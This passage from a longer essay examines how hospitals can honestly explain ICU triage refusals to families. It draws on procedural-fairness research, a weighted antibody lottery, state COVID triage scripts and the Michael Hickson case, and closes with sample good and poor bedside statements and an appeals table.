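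The hospital should explain that choosing would mean relying on a difference it can barely detect, and should also disclose that treating patients as equal saves fewer lives. In the simulation by Herington and colleagues, ranking by exact SOFA score saved about 17 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery, compared with 13 for New York's three broad tiers, with ties settled by lot. Treating so many patients as equal therefore meant about four more deaths per thousand. If a hospital called every lead under nine points a tie, so as to be 90 per cent sure of the rest, only C would be clearly ahead of E.

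### Running a lottery and telling the people who lost

*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien et al., 2023) describes a lottery that the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a system of 35 hospitals, held in the winter of 2021–22. The state had promised 450 doses of an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems. More than 200,000 patients might have qualified, so a committee limited the first draw to the 10,834 at greatest risk.

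Staff found these patients through their medical records and entered them in the draw automatically, because waiting for people to ask would have favoured those with good access to a doctor. Everyone had one entry except the 1,800 people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who had two. That gave them about a 7 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 3.6 per cent for everyone else. A team that could not see the patients' identities made the selection with a random number generator while two of its members watched.

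The weighting worked as intended, and 29 per cent of the winners came from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, compared with about 17 per cent in a simulated unweighted draw. But the winners were offered an unfamiliar drug in a telephone call from a stranger, and only 125 of the 450 received it. Another 181 declined it, 86 never answered the telephone, and most of the others turned out to be ineligible. Three of 41 Black winners received the drug, compared with 118 of 402 white winners.

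Staff called the winners using a plain-language script. McCreary and colleagues describe no message to the other 10,384 people, many of whom may not have known they were in a draw. The silence is less serious because the health system repeated the lottery about every two weeks and eventually offered the drug to everyone in the group, but it still left people at high risk without a reason to take extra care in the meantime.

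A short letter to them could have said, "We had 450 doses for 10,834 patients at very high risk, so we drew lots. You had about one chance in 28, and your name did not come up. People from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods had two entries, because COVID-19 has hit those neighbourhoods hardest. Nobody judged that you deserved the drug less or would benefit less. We will enter you in the next draw, in about two weeks. Two people watched this draw, and you can ask to see the record."

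A lottery is easier to explain than a forecast because nothing about the loser decided the result. The loser can still challenge who was in the draw, how many entries each person had and whether the staff ran it properly. If E lost a draw against A, the hospital would still have to defend including the two of them and leaving B out, and it could not honestly promise E another draw in two weeks. It should hold the draw in front of a witness who is not treating either patient and write down the result before anyone acts on it, because otherwise E's family would have only the hospital's word that a draw took place.

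## Whether explanations make a refusal seem fair

A witness and a written record make it harder for the hospital to mislead E's daughter, but she may still think the refusal unfair. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes people feel fairly treated, at first in courts and workplaces. More recently they have tested how people react when software makes the decision.

### What makes a procedure feel fair

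The same result can seem fair after one procedure and unfair after another. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker theorised that this depends on control, and that people find a result fairer when they can influence the evidence the decision-maker considers or change the decision itself (summarised in Lee, Jain and colleagues, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2019). E's daughter cannot change the number of beds, but she could tell the doctors that E climbed the stairs unaided last week, which might change the estimate for E.

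Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six criteria for a fair procedure.

| Criterion | What it requires | How E's hospital could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone | Staff bend the ranking for a family that argues well |
| Freedom from bias | No prejudice or personal interest | A doctor favours a colleague's mother |
| Accuracy | Good information | E's record contains another patient's blood test |
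| Correctability | A way to reverse mistakes | Nobody on duty can rerun the ranking |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of those affected | No kidney patient had a say in the rule |
| Ethicality | Respect for accepted moral standards | Staff mislead the family to avoid a scene |

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added that people treat a procedure as a sign of their standing. When someone in authority listens and takes the time to explain, people conclude that they matter. On this view, a doctor who listens to E's daughter does her some good even if E's estimate stays at 32 points.

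Researchers now usually distinguish between how fair people find the result, the process, their personal treatment and the information they receive. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) combined 25 years of research on organisations and found a correlation of 0.48 between the perceived fairness of the process and of the result. People who find the process fair therefore tend to find the result fair too, but there are many exceptions.

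The process also seems to matter more to people who lose, according to research by Brockner and Wiesenfeld cited in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018). E's daughter has far more reason than patient A's family to ask how the hospital chose, so a careless procedure will do the most damage with her. A careful one may still not make the refusal acceptable to her.

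### "We had no choice" and "it was right"

In *To justify or excuse?* (2003), Shaw, Wild and Colquitt pooled 54 samples of people who had or had not received an explanation for a decision. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought the decision was, and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The benefit was greater after bad outcomes, and in settings that affected people's material interests, relationships or moral standards, all of which a triage refusal affects.

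Excuses worked better than justifications. In this research, an excuse denies that the decision-maker had a real choice, while a justification accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right. Shaw and colleagues based their predictions on fairness theory, which holds that people blame a decision-maker when they believe that they would have been better off under a different decision, that the decision-maker could have acted differently (which an excuse disputes), and that the decision-maker should have done so (which a justification disputes).

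The excuse is true of the shortage on the night, because nobody could have produced a fourth bed by midnight. But the hospital had adopted the rule that gave A the bed and could have given it to E instead, so the excuse is false for that choice. An honest account therefore has to justify the ranking. The excuse for the shortage is itself only partly true if the hospital closed beds in the autumn that it could have kept open.

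The finding about excuses gives hospitals a reason to talk mostly about the shortage and leave out the rule. They may also be tempted to blame the computer, as Stanford's manager did. Such excuses may well succeed. Shapiro (1991), in *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, studied people who had just learned that someone had deceived them. Explanations reduced their disapproval, their sense of injustice and their wish to punish. The size of the effect depended partly on how honest the explainer seemed to them, so a dishonest explainer who seems honest could also reduce these reactions.

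### How much losing colours the judgement

People are also more likely to call a decision fair when it favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment on this with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read a description of the algorithm and its error rates, then learned whether they had passed. The researchers had chosen the results at random, and told the workers so at the end.

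Wang and colleagues analysed 579 responses. On a scale from 1 to 7, workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair than those who passed. Failing lowered the rating even among workers who had expected to fail. Bias against other people mattered less. Some workers read that the algorithm made mistakes about 10.7 per cent of women and 2.6 per cent of men, with similar gaps by age and race. They rated it only 0.41 points lower than workers who read that it treated every group alike.

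How the organisation built and used the algorithm hardly mattered on average. Wang and colleagues varied whether the organisation published details about the algorithm, who designed it, whether it learned from data or followed hand-written rules, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Together these factors explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

E's hospital therefore can't judge how fair its rule is by asking either family, because A's relatives will tend to overrate its fairness and E's will tend to underrate it. A satisfaction survey of intensive care patients would be even worse, because it would leave out everyone the hospital refused.

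### Which explanations help

Binns and colleagues compared several ways to explain a refusal. They first asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about fictional cases, such as a bank's computer turning down a loan. Many objected to decisions based on statistics about other people. One participant, reading about a similar employee who had done badly after a promotion, said the new candidate might do well. "I could be one of the 35," E said, making the same objection.

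They then ran two online experiments. In the larger one, 325 people read 12 refusals each. One group got no explanation, and each of the other groups saw a single style throughout: a list of influential facts, the changes that would have reversed the decision, a similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation. The style made little difference to how fair the refusals seemed. In the smaller one, 65 people saw several lenders or insurers refuse the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. When people could compare styles this way, refusals explained by a similar past case seemed least fair, especially compared with those explained by the changes that would have reversed the decision.

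E's family will probably hear only one explanation, so the larger experiment is the better guide, and it suggests that the hospital need not worry much about style. Participants also liked hearing what would have reversed a decision because it told the applicant what to do next, but E has no next step to take. The hospital should still avoid telling E's daughter about a similar patient who died, because one patient's death is poor evidence about E and the daughter will probably see that.

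People may also understand a decision without accepting it. In work by Binns and colleagues, understanding how a system decided had a correlation of only 0.36 with thinking that the person deserved the result.

The larger online experiment had about 65 people in each group, so it could have missed modest effects. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) had 4,250 participants, chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education. Each read three letters in which a public authority refused someone a bilingual nursery place, a transfer between refugee centres or a place on a master's course. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while others read that the decision was fully automated.

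When the letters gave no reason, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than human ones on a 7-point scale. Adding a reason specific to the applicant raised the ratings of human decisions by 0.7 to 0.8 points and of automated decisions by 1.1 to 1.2, which shrank the gap to about 0.2. This is good evidence for telling E's daughter why E in particular was refused, instead of handing her the policy.

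A full explanation can also make a decision seem less fair. Lee and colleagues asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks, worth $1 to $5 each, to keep. Everyone entered how much they wanted each item, and software worked out a division. The researchers then explained the software's rule and showed each group a table of what everyone had asked for and received.

Some people who had felt unfairly treated now saw that somebody else had wanted the item much more. Others had been content until they saw how unevenly the software had satisfied people. Eight participants found that they disagreed with the definition of fairness the software used. E's daughter could react in any of these ways on learning that A led by three points. She might be relieved that there was a reason or appalled that the gap was so small.

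### Having a say, and having a person involved

In the last stage of the snack experiment, the groups could discuss the division and change it. Participants thought the result was fairer afterwards, even though only 22 per cent of the groups had changed anything. Many had looked for a better division and found none. But every group went through the stages in the same order, so the improvement could have come from the discussion as much as from the power to change the result.

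Before the winter, a hospital could ask members of the public to divide three beds among five invented patients. Anyone who gives a bed to the patient in E's position will have to deny it to someone else. The hospital can't invite E's daughter and A's family to do this with the real beds.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of an explanation, a human check and a right to contest in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people to judge a bank that had refused a customer a loan. The explanation raised ratings of the information the customer received, and the right to contest raised ratings of the process. The process ratings better predicted how fair the whole decision seemed.

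Even so, participants tended to disagree that Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average agreement was −1.84 when Kim had no right to contest the decision and −0.81 or −0.65 when Kim had one, depending on the form of the right. E's daughter may likewise value a right of appeal and still feel that nobody has listened to her.

Having a person oversee the algorithm did not detectably change participants' overall rating of the process, and they thought it made the process slightly less consistent and more open to bias. Yet 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, for instance in borderline cases like E's. Other results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of staff review, while Henning and Langenbach cite earlier research in which more human oversight made public decisions seem fairer.

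People may want a human to decide because they expect a better decision. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people thought human judges fairer than AI judges, mainly because they expected the humans to be more accurate and thorough. Giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap.

Medical research has found similar results. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of studies that asked British participants about prioritising patients. Participants thought staff were better able to think, plan and feel, and that computer programs were better at avoiding bias and error. When the program performed better than staff, especially on bias and error, their preference switched from staff to the program.

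If people value a doctor's involvement because they expect care and accuracy, a doctor who approves every ranking within seconds offers them neither. The hospital shouldn't mention the doctor's signature to reassure E's daughter unless the doctor examined the case.

### From loans and snacks to intensive care

None of these experiments put anyone in E's position.

| Experiment | What was at stake | Did participants bear the loss themselves? | Were people competing for too few places? |
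|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Access to better-paid online work | Yes, until the researchers told them the truth | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Snacks | Yes | Yes |
| Binns and colleagues | Loans, insurance, promotion, a frozen account, a seat on a flight | No | Only clearly on the flight |
| Yurrita and colleagues | A loan for a holiday or a home | No | No |
| Henning and Langenbach | A nursery place, a transfer, a master's course | No | Mainly for nursery places |

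The flight is the most suggestive case for triage. An airline had sold too many tickets, and a computer chose which passengers to move to another flight. Almost all of the 19 people in the laboratory thought this was very unfair, so Binns and colleagues dropped the scenario from their online experiments. An explanation can't show much effect if nearly everyone gives the lowest rating. People may have objected because the airline had created the shortage itself, much as one Ontario participant blamed the government for the shortage of beds.

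Yurrita and colleagues tested whether higher stakes change the value of explanations and appeals. Participants agreed that a home loan mattered more than a holiday loan, but the stakes made no detectable difference to the effects. That is mildly encouraging, though Kim can apply to another bank for either loan, while E may be dead by the end of the week.

Layoffs come closer to a serious personal loss, and Lee and colleagues cite studies in which employers seemed fairer when they explained how they had chosen whom to dismiss. In their meta-analysis, Shaw and colleagues found that explanations helped most after bad outcomes and where moral questions were involved, which gives some reason to expect them to matter more in triage.

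But the outcome should also have a greater effect on how fair a triage decision seems. Missing an online qualification lowered perceived fairness by about one point, and a specific reason raised it by about as much among people judging a stranger's refusal. Losing a parent is far worse, and nothing suggests that a good explanation would have a correspondingly larger effect. People also seem to accept algorithms more readily for others than for themselves. Rolison and colleagues cite work by Longoni and colleagues in which people resisted medical assessments by computer because they thought the computer would overlook what was unique about them. They resisted less when the assessment was for an average person.

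Based on these findings, a hospital can reasonably give E's daughter the specific reason, hear what she knows about E, and offer her a real way to get a mistake corrected. But it should not expect effects of the same size, because an extra point on a fairness scale for a loan letter is weak evidence of how a bereaved family will feel.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Henning and Langenbach included one letter with almost no content. It stated that the authority had decided under the "applicable regulations", without naming any or applying them to the case. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to the fairness rating, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

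| Reason in the letter | Nursery place | Refugee transfer | Master's course |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| The general rule | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| The rule and why it led to this refusal | 1.46 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The sentence that gave no real reason made refusals seem fairer in every case, though usually less so than a real reason did. For the master's course, it worked better than stating the actual rule. When an official had signed the letter, it worked about as well as reasons specific to the student.

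The best-rated nursery letter is almost as troubling, because it did not reveal how the authority had decided which children got places. It told the mother that the nurseries she had chosen were full, an excuse that rated higher than telling her she could have had an offer if she had considered nurseries further away. The equivalent excuse for E would be "we had no beds left", which is true but omits that A got one.

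Empty reasons may work less well when people have more to lose from a refusal. In a 1978 experiment that Henning and Langenbach cite, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 93 per cent of people agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", about as many as for a real reason, compared with 60 per cent when no reason was given. For 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42 per cent agreed when given a real one. E's daughter has much more to lose than a few minutes, so she will probably examine the reason more closely, though a frightened or exhausted relative might not.

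Explanations can also lead people to blame the wrong person. After seeing the table of preferences, 12 of the people dividing snacks blamed any unfairness on whoever had entered the numbers, not on the software. That was somewhat reasonable for snacks, but if a hospital gave E's daughter a list of E's illnesses, it might make her think E had caused the refusal, even though the hospital had chosen what to count.

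A lack of complaints is weak evidence for similar reasons. Rolison and colleagues cite research in which people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they did not suspect the algorithm of prejudice. Yet a patient denied a bed because of bias loses just as much whether the decision came from a model or a doctor.

*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) hypothesizes that people judge a system mainly against their own understanding of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. This may explain why how fair a decision seems can differ from how fair it is. If the hypothesis is right, a hospital can make its rule seem fairer by correcting a family's understanding of it, but also by giving them a more flattering picture of the rule, which would not treat them fairly.

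Explanations can also improve the decisions themselves. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that they improved parole decisions that people made with AI. A doctor who has to write down why patient A came ahead of patient E may notice a mistake in either patient's record.

A hospital that wants to test its letters should therefore measure whether they help readers notice mistakes, as well as how fair they make a refusal seem. It could show volunteers some correct refusals and some with a planted error, such as a stroke the patient never had. Suppose one letter scores 5.2 out of 7 for fairness when the refusal is correct and 5.1 when it is faulty, while another scores 4.6 and 3.1. The second letter is the better explanation, even though the first is more soothing, because readers can tell from it when something has gone wrong.

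Wang and colleagues found a hint of this pattern. Publishing details about the algorithm barely changed its rating when it treated all groups alike, but lowered the rating by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points when it was biased. They tested ten such combinations, so this result could be chance. If it is real, openness helped people recognise an unfair system, and a hospital that looked only at average satisfaction would have treated the lower rating as a reason against openness.

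## Telling the patient or the family

E's daughter should hear the news first from a person, however well the hospital has tested its letter. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals and health authorities wrote scripts for this conversation in case they ran out of beds or ventilators. The scripts are kind and practical, and a hospital could reuse much of their wording, but the reason they give for a refusal is weak.

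### Who speaks, and when

The script in the Minnesota Department of Health's *Allocation of Ventilators and Related Scarce Critical Care Resources* (2020) begins before the hospital has refused anyone. It has staff tell every patient, whatever the diagnosis, that the scarcest treatments will go to "those who are more likely to benefit and recover" and that some people will have to go without. Staff also ask who should speak for the patient if the patient can't. E's daughter would therefore hear about the rule before she had any reason to think it would lead to E being refused treatment.

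If the hospital then refuses treatment, someone immediately tells the patient or whoever makes decisions for the patient. The speaker first asks what the person already understands and what worries them most, then gives the news slowly and asks them to repeat it in their own words. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge using protocolized communication* adds that staff should not encourage "any illusion of choice". When no bed is free, asking E's daughter whether she wants intensive care for E would only mislead her.

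A triage officer or team makes the decision, not the treating doctor. In Minnesota's plan, this lets the doctor argue for the patient while the triage team compares everyone on the same facts. The Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* also separates these roles to spare the treating staff some moral distress.

Somebody still has to tell the family, and hospitals have made different plans for doing so. The table compares those two plans with the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) and the *Patient Care Discussion Guide* (2020), which CHS, a Catholic hospital system in Buffalo, New York, wrote for its staff.

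| Plan | Who tells the family | Reason the family hears | Does the family hear about a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Department of Health | Each hospital decides | An evaluation of the patient's condition, using an assessment that applies to everyone | Yes, though there may be no time for one |
| Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network | The triage team | The clinical evaluation that applies to everyone | Yes, though there may be no time for one |
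| University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group | The triage officer and treating doctor work it out together | How the team decided, and the medical facts behind the decision | Yes |
| CHS | Usually the physician | There is a shortage, and the patient would not benefit | No |

*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) reports that triage teams in the Netherlands do not speak to families. This protects the team from pressure, so a family that argues well gains no advantage. But under this arrangement, E's daughter could not question anyone who took part in the comparison.

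The treating doctor, who knows E, should break the news and stay with the family. The triage officer has probably never met E but knows how A and E compared, and should join them, by telephone if necessary, to explain the ranking. The treating doctor, who may know nothing about A's estimate, then doesn't have to defend a decision that somebody else made. If E is awake, both of them should speak to E first.

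### What families would hear

Maryland recommends a five-step guide called SHARE for communicating the refusal itself. The speaker shows the guideline, gives the headline of what it means for the patient, affirms the care that will continue, responds to emotion, and emphasises that the same rules apply to everyone. In the sample wording, the doctor promises to treat the patient on an ordinary ward before saying that the patient will not go to intensive care. The last step includes the sentence "We are not singling you out." That may reassure E's daughter, but she could fairly reply that a rule can be bad even if the hospital applies it to everyone.

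Neither Minnesota's nor Maryland's script for a refused patient mentions the shortage. A daughter who missed the earlier talk, or was too frightened to take it in, would hear only that an assessment of E's condition had ruled out a ventilator. Under both plans, hospitals also draw lots between patients of about equal priority, but neither plan has wording for the person who loses the draw. Small differences in prognosis don't count under Minnesota's plan, so the hospital might well draw lots between A and E. If E lost, the script would attribute the result to a "careful evaluation of your condition".

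Minnesota and Maryland differ in what doctors say when a ventilator is taken away. In Minnesota, the doctor warns that the machine may go to patients who are "more likely to benefit and recover". In Maryland, the doctor gives about 24 hours' notice but explains only that the patient is not improving, not that somebody else needs the machine. Maryland's script for adults also misstates the scoring rule. Staff tell patients that the scoring considers their chance of surviving for a year, but the rule covers only the next 30 days, so an elderly or disabled patient could object to a test that the hospital never used.

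The Buffalo script does mention the shortage. The doctor then names the patient's other medical conditions and tells the family that the patient is "very unlikely to survive" and that a ventilator "would ultimately not benefit them". This would be false for E, since a bed would save about 32 of every 100 such patients, and absurd for B, who has an 80 per cent chance of survival with a bed. The script's answer to families who ask about discrimination lists age, race, insurance and several other things that don't affect the decision, but it leaves out disability.

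The University of California's plan comes closest to a full account. Families receive a spoken and written explanation of how the team decided, the medical facts, what could happen without critical care, what treatment is still available, and where to find support. E's daughter would still not learn how close the decision was or who chose the rule.

### What staff found hard

Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, observed 41 clinicians and ethicists in 12 simulations in Washington State and interviewed 21 of them afterwards. Each team read short, anonymous patient summaries and placed the patients in five categories by their chance of leaving hospital alive. The teams did not know how many beds there were.

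Many participants struggled to judge patients they could not see, and when in doubt they tended to choose the more hopeful category. In a real shortage, this could move one patient ahead of another whose notes happened to be clearer. Teams worked faster as the session went on, and one emergency doctor called the later decisions "clearer, but also colder".

Remembering that they were only one part of a larger process understandably helped participants, but it could leave E's daughter with nobody who feels responsible for the refusal. The triage team would have chosen E's category, and somebody else would have matched the categories to the beds. Participants weren't sure who would speak to families. One doctor supposed that the triage team "might be the one that has to go tell the family". Another could accept refusing a ventilator only if the patient was certain to get palliative care, and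 otherwise felt, "We're just passing out ventilators and feeling horrible about it."

Abma and colleagues gave eight Dutch triage teams from four hospitals the files of invented patients. Under the Dutch guidelines, a team may choose the patient with the better chance of survival only if the difference is more than 20 per cent. If later steps, such as comparing age groups, don't settle the matter, the team draws lots. Several doctors disliked the idea of a draw, and one thought his team had looked for medical differences to avoid it. In a group discussion, two intensive care doctors described how a difference of 10 per cent might become 20 if one patient wanted to fight and the other did not want a long rehabilitation.

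A family would then hear that someone else had a better chance of survival, when the real reason was a doctor's impression of the patient's willpower, and the written record would support the false reason. Four teams considered an otherwise healthy 40-year-old man with Down syndrome, and two of them also ranked him lower because they thought he would need the ventilator for longer. Length of stay was a permitted reason, so his family would probably never learn that the team had based its estimate on his disability.

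These studies tested how staff choose, but nobody in them had to tell a family the decision. *Data and debriefing observations on healthcare simulation* describes a planned exercise in which staff would have to tell a 65-year-old woman struggling to breathe that the hospital has no bed for her. Her son would then pull out a gun. Most staff would learn more from practising with a frightened relative who keeps asking why.

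Doctors who did this work in practice found it worse. In *Moral Distress Trajectories of Physicians 1 Year after the COVID-19 Outbreak*, one doctor recalled feeling "like a judge who should play God" and becoming "like a robot to survive". Doctors were also distressed that the selection criteria kept changing and that colleagues interpreted them differently. A hospital should date its script and update it whenever the rule changes, or the doctor may end up defending an outdated rule to E's daughter.

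### Michael Hickson

Michael Hickson of Texas had a cardiac arrest in 2017. The arrest and the effort to revive him left him with a brain injury and paralysed in all four limbs. In June 2020 he entered a hospital in Austin with pneumonia, sepsis and suspected COVID-19. He died on 11 June, aged 46, after the hospital ended treatment and moved him to hospice care, according to GPB's *One Man's COVID-19 Death Raises The Worst Fears Of Many People*.

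His wife, Melissa, had recorded a doctor explaining why, and the television station KHOU published part of the conversation. The doctor said treatment would not improve her husband's quality of life. She replied, "Being able to live isn't improving the quality of life?" The doctor said that spending more than two weeks on a ventilator, full of lines and tubes, was not an improvement.

Hickson's family sued, and Jones (2026), an opinion by a federal appeals judge, sets out their allegations, which the court had to treat as true at that stage. They say a score taken on arrival put his chance of survival at 70 per cent and that he had recovered from similar infections before. A doctor told his wife that his quality of life was "different" from that of patients who could walk and talk. The hospital then stopped his antibiotics, food and fluids. When his condition improved three days later, staff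 questioned whether he still belonged in hospice care but never restarted life-sustaining treatment. His wife learned of his death from a hospice worker, who told her his body was on its way to a funeral home.

The hospital, by contrast, told reporters that Hickson's prognosis was dire and that invasive treatment would have been pointless and cruel. Costa (2026), the hospital's lawyer, states in *Application for an Extension of Time* that the doctors judged further curative treatment futile and that Hickson's guardian consented to hospice care. The guardian was an outside agency, which a court had appointed temporarily because one of Hickson's sisters had contested his wife's application for guardianship.

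In February 2026 the appeals court allowed the disability claims to go ahead. It held that patients can sue if a hospital denies them treatment solely because of a disability, but it did not decide whether that had happened here. In September the hospital asked the US Supreme Court to extend its deadline for seeking review to 23 October. Costa argues that other appeals courts have rejected such claims when the disability is related to the illness that needs treatment.

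Neither the opinion nor the hospital's filing mentions a shortage of beds, so this was not a triage refusal like E's. It matters here because of the reason the doctor gave Hickson's wife. When a doctor calls a treatment futile, he is predicting that it will not work, and another doctor can check that against the records. Citing a low quality of life is a judgement about whether the patient's survival is worth having, and Hickson's wife knew far more about his life than the doctor did. *Ableism and Quality of Life During the Coronavirus Pandemic*, a physician's commentary in The Hospitalist, points out that the hospital's public statement was about medical impossibility, while the recording was about quality of life.

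Even if the doctors did believe treatment was futile, the recorded explanation did not convey that. E's daughter will likewise remember what the doctor said at the bedside, whatever is in the letter. The doctor therefore needs to know the recorded reason before speaking and keep to it. If the doctor privately thinks a different reason decided the matter, the hospital should reopen the decision before anyone talks to the family. Staff also need to know who has legal authority to decide for the patient, and to ask that person early for permission to keep close relatives informed.

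### What software may do

A model has estimated E's chances, and the hospital could also use software to help explain the result. Some participants in the Washington simulations objected to leaving the decision to a computer. One ethicist told Butler and colleagues, "We're the ones who make the numbers mean something," and an emergency doctor thought that struggling over a decision honoured the patient in a way that following an algorithm could not. But these were the views of individual staff, and E's daughter would still need to be told the reason for the decision, however much a doctor had struggled over it.

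The fairness experiments described earlier suggest that families might accept software that helps prepare the reasons, as long as a person delivers them. This evidence is indirect, because no one in those experiments was talking to an AI system about a dying parent.

Software is best suited to gathering the facts. It can collect the number of beds, the rule, E's estimates, the gap and the name of the person who approved the ranking, which are otherwise spread among several people. It must use the figures from the moment of the decision. If the model runs again at midnight and E's estimated gain has fallen to 28 points, quoting the new figure in a letter will make the decision look clearer than it was.

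A language model could also turn those facts into a plain letter, or translate the letter into the daughter's first language. The hospital should give the model the recorded reason and never ask it to work out a reason itself, because it can produce a convincing one that played no part in the decision. A simple program can check every figure against the record, but a person who knows the case should read the letter, and someone who speaks the language should check any translation.

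Answering later questions is a promising use for the software, because families often think of them when no doctor is free. E's daughter could ask what "32 points" means at three in the morning, as many times as she needed to. The software should answer only from E's record and the published rule, reveal nothing about A, and tell her when it can't answer. If she mentions that E never had the stroke listed in the notes, it must alert a doctor immediately, because a correction might still change the decision.

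The AI should not deliver the refusal. The speaker has to notice whether the daughter has understood, wait while she cries, and act on anything new she says about E. She is also entitled to raise her objections with someone who can do something about them. An automatic message is fine for telling people in a waiting room that they will wait another 20 minutes, but not for telling someone that a parent will probably die. If no doctor can come, a nurse or chaplain with a written statement and a doctor on the telephone would be better than a chatbot.

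The hospital also has to make sure families don't first learn of a triage decision from software. The Minnesota Department of Health requires staff to enter every triage decision in the patient's electronic record. If families can read that record online, the hospital should delay showing them the entry for the short time it takes to speak to them.

### A statement to E's family

Suppose E is now too drowsy to follow a conversation, so the treating doctor speaks to E's daughter. The names and arrangements are invented.

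| What the doctor says | Why |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry. We can't give E an intensive care bed tonight, and without one I expect that E will die." | This is the news, in words that are hard to mistake. Maryland's guide would begin with the care E will get, which is gentler, but a frightened relative might then miss the refusal. The doctor should stop here and wait. |
| "Five people needed a bed and we had three. We asked the other hospitals nearby, and none had room." | The shortage is the reason anyone had to go without. The doctor can include the second sentence only if staff really did ask. |
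| "We give beds to the people whose chance of surviving would rise most, because that should save the most lives. You may think that's the wrong rule." | This gives the rule and the reason for it, without pretending that E or the family agreed to it. |
| "A computer model makes the estimates, and Dr Hall, who is in charge of triage tonight, checked them. Out of 100 people like E, we'd expect about 35 to live with a bed and about 3 without one." | The forecast describes a group, so it doesn't claim to know what will happen to E. It also makes clear that a bed could have helped. |
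| "The last bed went to someone whose chance would rise by 35 points. E's would rise by 32. That's very close, and there is about one chance in three that E would have gained more." | The daughter learns how narrow the decision was, but not how ill A is. The hospital needs to have measured the model's errors before it quotes the one in three. |
| "Nobody judged how good E's life is. We looked only at the chance of surviving." | Hickson's wife heard the opposite. The hospital must first check the triage team's notes as well as the model. If long-standing kidney disease lowered E's estimate, the doctor should add that. |
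| "Dr Ellis, our medical director, approved the rule and answers for it. Her number is on this sheet." | The daughter can take her objection to the rule to someone with the power to change it. |
| "E will stay on this ward with oxygen, antibiotics and medicine for breathlessness, and you can stay too. Whenever a bed comes free, we'll consider E again." | Naming the treatments shows that staff have not given up on E. |
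| "If we've got a fact wrong, or you know something that isn't in the notes, tell me now. A doctor who had no part in this will check it and can change the decision." | A correction is most useful while E is alive. |

The statement takes about two minutes to read aloud, but the doctor shouldn't read it all at once. After explaining the shortage, the doctor can ask whether the daughter wants to hear how the hospital chose. Some people will not want percentages that night, and they can read the figures on the sheet later. The doctor should still tell everyone about E's care and how to correct a mistake.

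If the hospital had drawn lots between A and E, the doctor would replace the comparison with something like "E and another patient were too close for us to tell apart, so we drew lots for the last bed, and E lost."

The poor version below is shorter and could easily sound kinder.

| What the doctor says | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Unfortunately, E isn't a candidate for intensive care." | It implies that E was too ill for a bed, when the hospital had run out of them. |
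| "With kidneys like that, a bed wouldn't have made any difference." | It is false, and it blames E's illness for the hospital's choice. |
| "You also have to ask what sort of life it would be." | Quality of life is not part of the rule, and refusing a disabled patient on that ground may be illegal. |
| "Our AI system assesses everybody objectively." | It doesn't mention what the system measures or how uncertain the result was, and it hides the fact that people chose the rule. |
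| "We'll keep E comfortable." | The daughter can't tell whether E will still get antibiotics and oxygen, or only pain relief. |
| "I know how hard this is. The chaplain is on her way." | The sympathy is welcome, but the daughter has not learned that she can challenge anything. |

If E's daughter hears the poor version, she might go home believing that nothing could have saved her parent. She would then have no reason to mention that E climbed the stairs unaided last week, which might have changed the estimate.

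## Appeals, errors and correction afterwards

Suppose the doctor gives the better statement, and E's daughter answers with three complaints. She says that E never had the stroke listed in the notes, and that the model doesn't use the fact that E climbed the stairs unaided last week. She also thinks it is wrong to rank people by gain when her parent is the one most likely to die without a bed.

Each type of complaint needs a different person to hear it, on a different timescale. Legal requests for information usually take weeks, so the hospital has to set up faster routes itself.

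| Complaint | Who can judge it | How soon | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The notes are wrong." | A doctor outside the triage team who can rerun the ranking | Within half an hour | E's place tonight |
| "The model doesn't fit E." | A specialist in E's illness, by telephone if necessary | Within hours | E's place, if a bed is still free, and later the model |
| "The rule is unjust." | Whoever adopted the rule, a regulator, a legislature or a court | Months or years | The rule for later patients |

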